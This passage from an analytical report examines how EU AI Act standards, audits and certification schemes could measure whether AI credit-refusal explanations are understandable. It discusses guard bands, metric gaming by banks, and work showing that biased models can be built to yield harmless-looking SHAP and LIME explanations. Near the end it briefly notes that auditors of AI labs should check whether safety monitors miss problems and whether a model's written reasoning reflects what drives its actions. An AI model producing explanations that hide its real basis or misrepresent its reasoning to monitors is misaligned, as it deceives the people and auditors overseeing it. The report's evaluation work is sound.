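The European standards have more legal weight than the others. Once the EU cites a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, providers who follow it are presumed to comply with the matching parts of the AI Act. According to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, a standard must contain verifiable requirements to give this presumption, not only guidance and recommendations.

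EN 18286, published in 2026, covers quality management for the purposes of the EU AI Act. It deals with how a provider organises its work, so following it is not evidence that people can understand a particular explanation.

The more relevant document is prEN 18229 ("prEN" marks a European draft). Its structure has changed several times. An earlier plan put logging, transparency and human oversight together in the first part. In March 2026, *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the Serbian standards body ISS, still listed the third part as covering both transparency and oversight. Transparency and oversight now have separate parts.

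The draft logging part of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, released for comment in May 2026, would require systems to record events automatically, with stricter requirements for more serious risks. For example, if a possible harm is irreversible, the provider would have to ensure that logs are kept until someone can identify the harm and its cause. The draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from logs how a system was working, whereas in metrology the term refers to a chain of calibrations. Its clauses cover events, storage, biometric identification and documentation, but not whether a reader understands a decision. Good logs would still help an auditor reproduce an old explanation.

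A comprehensibility metric would belong in the transparency and oversight parts. Their published scopes, in CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* for transparency and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* for oversight, cover "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" and mention no metric or threshold. This is weak evidence that there won't be one, because a number could appear in a clause or an annex. The Joint Research Centre's brief, which gives a better idea of what to expect, calls for transparency information that is "understandable for its intended audience" and for criteria for testing whether oversight measures work, "involving natural persons as required". The second phrase would allow tests with real loan officers.

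Little time remains to finish the standards before the rules for credit scoring apply. CEN plans to publish the logging part on 30 May 2027, a year after it went out for comment and six months before the rules apply. DIN lists the transparency part, also called *AI trustworthiness framework*, as a January 2027 draft, still under an old title about accuracy and robustness. If that part also takes about a year to go from draft to publication, it will appear around the time the rules begin to apply, and the EU would still have to assess it and cite it in the Official Journal.

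Even a threshold in the transparency part would have limited legal effect, because the presumption of conformity covers the provider's duties under provisions such as Articles 13 and 14 but not Article 86 or the GDPR. A vendor could therefore hold a valid declaration of conformity while its customer, the bank, sent letters that broke the law.

### Whether the law should use a metric

Sovrano and colleagues made the case for a metric in 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal. They argued that explainability has two functions in the Act. It helps users operate a system properly, and it helps authorities and providers check that the system complies with the other requirements. A metric would be useful first to the committee that writes a standard and later to whoever verifies that a product meets it. They concluded that such a metric must be at least:

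- risk-focused, so that it measures how well explanations let people assess risks to the rights of those affected
- model-agnostic, so that it works for every kind of AI system under the Act
- goal-aware, so that it adapts to the needs of different readers and uses
- intelligible and accessible, with a public method and reproducible results

These demands are sensible, but each existing metric meets only a few of them. Deletion scores have a public method and work with many kinds of model, but they give the same result whether the reader is a developer or a first-time borrower. Forward simulation can be adapted to the reader and works with any model, but it doesn't show whether people can recognise a risk to their rights. Error detection comes closer to showing this, for example if loan officers have to find refusals that depend on a protected attribute.

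Two of the demands also make measurement difficult. Sovrano and colleagues want a metric to consider as many potential readers as possible, because it is hard to know in advance who will read an explanation. But a well-specified measurand needs a narrow population, so separate results for each group would be a better way to make a metric goal-aware. Sovrano and colleagues also count subjective evaluation as a threat to reproducibility. This is a fair objection to satisfaction ratings, but a panel of readers who answer fixed questions can give repeatable results, as odour panels do.

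Their analysis predates Article 86 and the C-203/22 ruling, which give the person affected by a decision a much larger role. The judgment also provides much of the argument for leaving the test to context and the courts rather than standardising it. The Court compared the language versions of "meaningful information" and found that the Dutch and Portuguese words emphasise usefulness, the Romanian word relevance, and the Spanish and Polish words importance. The English and German words can refer both to intelligibility and to the value of the information. The Court treated all these meanings as complementary, so a single score for intelligibility would leave most of them out.

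The Court left the judges in Vienna to decide whether a counterfactual would be enough for CK. They can consider her letter, her data and what she was trying to contest, which a general threshold can't take into account. The Joint Research Centre similarly says that a standard may not be able to prescribe thresholds or measures for accuracy and oversight that cover every system. A fixed score would also give banks a target they could reach without helping the applicant.

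Courts are slow and see very few letters. In CK's case, which concerned a contract for €10 a month, more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the judgment in Luxembourg, and the case then went back to Vienna. Most refused applicants will never sue. Banks also have to design their letters before any judge sees them, and a judge can easily misjudge how a first-time borrower would understand one.

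The brief's approach to accuracy is a reasonable compromise. Under it, standards would specify how providers choose, justify and report their metrics and thresholds, without setting the same threshold for every system. For refusal letters, a standard could require the bank to name its intended readers, test a sample of them on a stated task, and report the share who passed, with the uncertainty. A court could then use that result as evidence in deciding whether the letter was good enough for the applicant who complained.

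## How comprehensibility indicators work in audits and certificates

A bank can test its refusal letters on borrowers and report the result with its uncertainty, but someone still has to decide whether the result is good enough. An auditor examines evidence and reports findings. A certifier also states in writing that something meets specified requirements, and so has to turn a range of reasonable values into a yes or no.

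A system can be easy to audit and still hard to understand. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) treats auditability, transparency and explainability as distinct, although the last two contribute to the first. For example, a bank with complete logs and an open model could satisfy its auditors even if no applicant understood the letters explaining its decisions.

### Certifying an organisation or a product

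ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal checks. Auditors read documents, interview staff and sample records to check whether the organisation follows the standard and its own rules. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the certifiers, including what their auditors must know. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation service, checks the competence of certifiers. In 2025 it took applications for a pilot that applies ISO/IEC 17021-1 to ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

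None of this requires a comprehensibility score. Suppose the bank's policy is to test its letters on readers every year, with a target of 60% passing. The auditor can check that the tests took place and that someone acted on bad results. A bank with a target of 30% could get the same certificate if it justified the target and followed its procedures.

In product certification, a laboratory tests the product itself. ISO/IEC 17025 sets requirements for the laboratory's methods, its treatment of uncertainty and the rule it uses to turn a result into a statement of conformity. ISO/IEC 17065 covers the body that issues the certificate and requires the final decision to be made by people who took no part in the evaluation.

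Some product requirements don't involve a number. For example, an auditor can check the requirement "Every letter states whether each factor was too high or too low" by reading the letters. But some readers will understand a letter and others won't, so a certificate that readers understand it needs a pass mark.

Adel and colleagues argue that AI certification should have three dimensions: management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, criteria for trustworthiness, and tests of the AI components. They add that interaction between people and AI requires measures beyond the traditional ones. For the refusal letters, this would mean setting a criterion for what readers should be able to do and including readers in the test.

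Explanations can also serve as evidence for certifying something other than comprehensibility. *Explainable AI* (2026) contrasts "trust by performance", where a certifier looks only at how well a system does its job, with "trust by understanding", where explanations also help to reveal why it might fail. Engineers or auditors read these explanations, which have to be faithful to the system but may be highly technical. If a bank earned a certificate this way, the certificate would not be evidence that customers understood the bank's decisions.

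### From a claim to a result

To get a product certificate for its letters, the bank must first state a testable claim, for example that first-time borrowers who have read the letter can predict whether the model would approve an altered version of the application.

The certifier should then recruit the borrowers itself, pick the letters at random and write the 20 altered applications. The right answers come from running the bank's model on those applications, so the test can detect an unfaithful letter as well as an unclear one. If the letter gives late payments as the reason but the model relied on debt, even people who understood the letter will get the questions about late payments wrong. The test can only detect unfaithful letters this way if some questions change factors the letter names and others change factors it leaves out.

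A second group should answer the same questions without the letter, because borrowers already know that debt counts against them. Suppose people with the letter average 0.69 and people without it average 0.64. Most of the score would then come from common sense. With 51 people in each group and a similar spread of results, the gain of 0.05 has an uncertainty of about ± 0.09, so the true gain could easily be zero. A standard could set separate requirements for the score and the gain.

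The result for the letter itself is 0.69 ± 0.066, the same as for the fully faithful explanations in the experiment with coloured curves. If the pass mark is 0.65, the letter neither clearly passes nor clearly fails, because the pass mark falls within the range of 0.624 to 0.756. Counting only sampling error, there is roughly an 11% chance that the true average is below the pass mark.

### Guard bands and who bears the risk

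Laboratories deal with such cases by agreeing on a decision rule before the test. The rule may include a guard band, a margin between the pass mark and the result the product has to reach. Laboratories often make this margin as wide as the expanded uncertainty, here 0.066.

| Decision rule | Lowest result that passes | Verdict on 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| No guard band | 0.65 | Pass |
| Guard band against wrong passes | 0.716 | Fail |
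| Guard band against wrong failures | 0.584 | Pass |

A letter whose true average is just under 0.65 passes almost half the time without a guard band, and the applicants bear the consequences. A guard band against wrong passes cuts this to about 2%, but it shifts more of the risk to the bank, because a letter with a true average of 0.69 would then fail about four times in five.

The third rule suits a regulator that has to prove a breach. German police, for example, subtract 3 km/h from a speed camera's reading at speeds up to 100 km/h before they fine a driver. If a regulator treated the letters the same way, a result of 0.62 would lead to neither a certificate nor a fine.

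Some laboratories report a "conditional pass" when a result is above the limit by less than the measurement uncertainty. This is more informative than a plain pass, though a vendor may well omit the word "conditional" in its advertising.

For refusal letters, the guard band against wrong passes seems the fairest choice. A wrong pass could leave thousands of applicants with a confusing letter, while a bank whose letter wrongly fails can pay for a larger test. With about 560 readers, the sampling uncertainty falls to ± 0.02 and the required result falls to 0.67. A letter with a true average of 0.69 would then pass about 98% of the time. The bank should have to fix the number of readers in advance. Otherwise, it could keep adding readers until the letter happened to pass.

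The guard band also gives laboratories a reason to understate their uncertainty. With the invented allowances for recruitment and question wording, the uncertainty for 51 readers was ± 0.13, which would raise the required result to 0.78. A laboratory that left out both allowances would require only 0.716, and banks would prefer to hire it. The standard must therefore specify which sources of uncertainty every laboratory has to include.

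### What existing schemes check

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which certifies aircraft, is adapting its rules to AI. In a conference paper from September, EASA (2026) writes that the level of explanation "should be fit for the safety and operational context". It suggests that aviation authorities ask, among other things, how an applicant has dealt with alerts, explanations and training, and whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. An applicant answers with documents and validation evidence. The paper gives no minimum score for explanations.

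EASA classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems can decide or act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. In its June draft of new guidance, EASA (2026) notes that the user of a Level 3 system may be remote or not present at all during an operation. Nobody could then use an explanation during the operation, but accident investigators would still need one afterwards, so the intended reader of an explanation depends on the system's level.

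Much of this is still only proposed. The June draft was open for comment until August. A separate November 2025 proposal on EASA's website contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal was due in 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation.

Singapore's AI Verify, a testing framework the government launched in 2022, doesn't lead to a certificate. A company answers a list of process questions, with documents as evidence, and runs software tests on its own model. For explainability, the software uses methods such as SHAP to calculate which inputs mattered most, and puts the results in a report. AI Verify sets no pass mark for these results. A company can therefore show that it can produce feature attributions, but not that they are faithful to the model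 or that a customer could use them.

The French laboratory LNE has offered certification for AI since 2021. Its certificate covers a company's processes for designing, developing, evaluating and maintaining AI systems, so it is closer to ISO/IEC 42001 than to a test of a letter explaining a decision. In Germany, the Fraunhofer institute IAIS published an assessment catalogue in 2021, with transparency as one of six dimensions. A company using the catalogue analyses what could go wrong if people can't understand its system, sets targets, documents its measures and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. The catalogue treats transparency for users separately from transparency for experts. A company could use a comprehension test as part of its argument, but it would choose the target itself.

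Medical device regulators have more experience of testing with people. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts published transparency principles for devices that use machine learning, but set no numerical limits. The FDA's older usability guidance is more specific. For devices where mistakes could cause serious harm, it recommends that at least 15 people from each group of users try the device in realistic conditions and answer questions about essential information. If 10% of users would make a certain mistake, a test with 15 people has about a 79% chance of revealing it. The manufacturer has to investigate each serious mistake, even if the average results are good.

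The closest thing to a pass mark for comprehensibility is in the EU's rules for medicine leaflets. Manufacturers have to test package leaflets on potential patients. Under the European Commission's 2009 guideline, at least 90% of participants should be able to find a piece of information, and 90% of those should show that they understand it, so about 81% of all participants should do both.

Leaflet tests typically involve about 20 people. If 17 succeed, the result is 85%, but the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 64 to 95%. A guard band would make the test nearly impossible to pass, so in practice patients bear the risk of a leaflet passing when it shouldn't. Leaflets are also easier to test than refusal letters, because every patient gets the same text and the manufacturer knows the right answers in advance. Even so, leaflet tests show that a regulator can measure comprehension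 without first agreeing on a definition of understanding.

| Scheme | Main evidence on explanations | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's guidance and proposals | Documents and validation evidence | No general score |
| AI Verify | Documents and a technical test | None |
| LNE | Documents and audits of processes | No comprehension score |
| Fraunhofer IAIS | A documented argument, with tests where useful | The company sets its own |
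| FDA usability guidance | Tests with users | None, but each serious mistake needs investigation |
| EU medicine leaflets | Tests with readers | 90% find the information, and 90% of those understand it |

### A proposed score for "explainability debt"

Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, proposes a number that an organisation could track continuously and show to auditors. "Explainability debt" is his term for decisions that a system can't explain to the required standard. Each explanation gets a quality score:

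Q = 0.5·EC + 0.3·CMC + 0.2·TS

Explanation confidence (EC) is the share of the variation in the model's predictions explained by its eight most important features. Cross-method consistency (CMC) measures how closely SHAP and LIME agree on the order of the features. Temporal stability (TS) measures how similar the explanations for similar decisions remain from week to week. Q is the weighted sum of the three, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If their values are 0.90, 0.40 and 0.85, Q is 0.45 + 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.74. The case study required at least 0.75, so this decision would count as debt.

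The Explainability Debt Score (EDS) is the share of sampled decisions for which no available method reaches the threshold. Six other instruments build on it. One fits a straight line to the weekly scores to predict when they will reach a limit, and another checks the riskiest types of decision every day against a stricter threshold of 0.90. The other four trace the causes of a rise in the score, record whether experts accept the explanations, send decisions to human reviewers and suggest repairs.

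Pathak's evidence is one case study of a fraud detection system that handled 50,000 transactions a day. Its accuracy held at 98.46% for a year while the EDS rose from 0.11 to 0.23. He reports that the score grew by 0.008 a week and that his method predicted six months ahead when the score would exceed the limit of 0.25. He also reports that 78% of the debt was in transactions above $10,000.

These figures don't fit together. A rise from 0.11 to 0.23 over 51 weeks is about 0.002 a week. At that rate the score would reach 0.25 around week 60, not in week 50 as predicted. Pathak counts the limit as breached in week 52, when the score was 0.23. Large transactions made up 12% of the total, so they would add only 0.12 to the score even if every one failed, but he attributes 0.18 to them. The weekly samples deliberately included a higher proportion of large transactions, which could explain some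 of the difference, but then the EDS would no longer be the share of all decisions in debt.

The paper also gives no results from the experts who were supposed to judge the explanations every month. The three components of Q measure concentration, agreement and stability, and an explanation can have all three without being faithful or understandable. For example, a credit model with eight inputs or fewer always gets an EC of 1, because the top eight features include every input.

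Pathak presents TRACE as a way to comply with Article 13 of the AI Act. He says the article applies from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it for high-risk systems. He has applied for a patent on parts of the framework and hopes it will become an industry standard, so independent tests would be especially valuable.

Two of his ideas are worth keeping even if the score is dropped. Reporting results separately for each type of decision can reveal a problem that an average hides, and reporting them weekly can show an auditor whether explanations are getting worse. A bank could do both with a better indicator.

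Pathak himself asks whether an organisation could improve its EDS without improving anything else. He thinks the consistency and stability components are the easiest to game, and leaves the question to future research.

### When a certificate depends on a score

Evite and colleagues interviewed finance professionals, who treated compliance as non-negotiable, while ease of understanding mainly affected whether people adopted a tool. If compliance required a certain comprehensibility score, banks would probably work hard to reach it, but the easiest way to do so might not help the applicant.

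One way is to tune the explanation to the metric. A bank can shorten its letters to meet a size limit, smooth its attributions to pass a stability test, or write a template around the kinds of question that comprehension tests usually contain. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a team that keeps whatever raises the score will find these changes by trial and error. Manipulation can also be deliberate. Pathak cites work by Slack and colleagues showing that it is possible to build a biased model for which SHAP and LIME produce harmless-looking explanations.

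The bank also chooses the explanation method, and often its settings. Suppose it writes ten versions of a letter, all with a true average of 0.62, tests each on 51 readers, and submits the version that scores highest. The chance that at least one version reaches the pass mark of 0.65 by luck is about 87%. If a guard band raises the required result to 0.716, the chance falls to about 2%. The guard band therefore gives some protection against this selection, but a certifier gets better evidence by testing the chosen letter again on new readers.

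An accurate test result can also go out of date. A management system certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. A bank that retrains its credit model every three months would use about twelve versions in that time. A certificate for a refusal letter applies only to the model version that the laboratory tested, and a new version may refuse people for different reasons even if the letter's wording stays the same.

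### Several metrics, hidden cases, access and retesting

Requiring several metrics makes tuning harder if the metrics have different weaknesses, as coverage and length do. Deletion and a close variant of it offer much less protection, because the same trick may work on both. The gaming field in the XAI Evaluation Card could help a standards committee choose a combination. The committee should set a separate minimum for each metric, because an average would let a very clear letter make up for the false reasons it gives.

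Hidden test cases stop a bank from writing its letters around known questions. The certifier would select the altered applications only after the bank had finalised the model and the letter. Questions leak after repeated use, so the certifier needs a steady supply of new ones of similar difficulty. Exam boards have the same problem, and many use Rasch models or similar methods to place new questions on the same difficulty scale as old ones.

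An auditor with access to the model can make a much more direct check. Suppose the bank's letters all say what change would have led to approval. The auditor could take 200 letters, make the stated change in each application and run the model again. If the model approves 190 of them, 95% of the statements are true, with a sampling uncertainty of about 3 percentage points. The test needs no panel of readers and is hard to game as long as the auditor picks the letters and runs the same version of the model that made the decisions. The bank would still need evidence that applicants understand the letters.

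Banks may resist giving this access. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that assurance firms often struggle to get the information they need, because their clients worry about confidentiality, or don't know what to share and fear sharing too much. A firm may need anything from a few documents to access to a model's inner workings. One remedy is a secure environment in which an auditor can test a model without taking a copy of it. The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined have piloted one for AI evaluations. Such an environment would suit the check on the 200 letters well, since that check only requires running the model.

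Retesting with a new panel of readers after each quarterly model update would be expensive. Computed metrics may be more useful for deciding when to retest than as pass marks. The bank could run each new version on the same thousand applications and count how often the main reason for refusal changes. Frequent changes would trigger a new test with readers. If there were few, that would be weak evidence that the old result still applies, and the certifier should still repeat the full test at fixed intervals.

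The FDA has a related arrangement for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future changes to its software and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A bank and its certifier could similarly agree that routine retraining needs only the computed check, while adding a new input, such as the applicant's postcode, requires a test with new readers.

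### The market for AI auditors in late 2026

The UK roadmap, which the previous government published in September 2025, counts more than 524 AI assurance companies, with an estimated 12,500 employees. It values the market at about £1 billion in 2024 and projects that it will exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption are reduced.

Buyers can't easily tell how good these services are. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, none of the existing certifications for AI assurance skills came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. It also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

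In its roadmap, the department considers three ways to improve quality: professional certification or registration for auditors, certification of the processes they use, and accreditation of their firms. It prefers the first for now because it thinks the market is too immature for the other two. It warns that certifying assurance processes could imply a consensus that doesn't exist, and this concern applies strongly to tests of comprehension. The roadmap does not cover certification of AI products.

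The roadmap groups the market's problems under quality, skills, access to information, and innovation. Neither these headings nor the actions proposed under them address whether people can understand AI decisions. The planned work on access could help, because an auditor can't check a bank's stated reasons without being able to run the model. An £11 million fund for new assurance methods could pay for a comprehension test, although its stated focus is the risks of highly capable AI.

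In the US, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, promising to bring in outside auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers the companies are to set up: internal controls on their most capable models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members. The controls cover what models can do, whether they behave as intended, and risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats. Mascellino's account of the four layers does not mention explanations or comprehensibility.

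According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

These audits could still involve comprehensibility indirectly, if a company's safety controls include a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning. The auditor should then check how often the monitor misses problems and whether the written reasoning reflects what drives the model's actions.

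The accord also doesn't specify what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the gap is real. She gives the example of an evaluator who helped design the controls under review, and warns that customers can mistake a narrow finding for a general endorsement. With refusal letters, the same problems would arise if the firm that wrote a bank's templates also tested them, or if a bank advertised a certificate for its mortgage letters as though it covered all the bank's lending.

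*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes to remedy the confusion over scope with AI Assurance Levels, which would standardise what different audits can and cannot conclude. It recommends AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It also calls for credible oversight of auditors and rapid growth in their numbers. The levels concern companies' claims about safety and security, but a similar scale could work for explanations. The lowest level might mean that an auditor had read the bank's documents, the next that the auditor had checked the stated reasons against the model, and the highest that borrowers had passed a test.

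Desai also describes a new offering that combines an established type of audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. A bank that retrains its model every three months would need comprehension checks about as often, and these would require paid readers.
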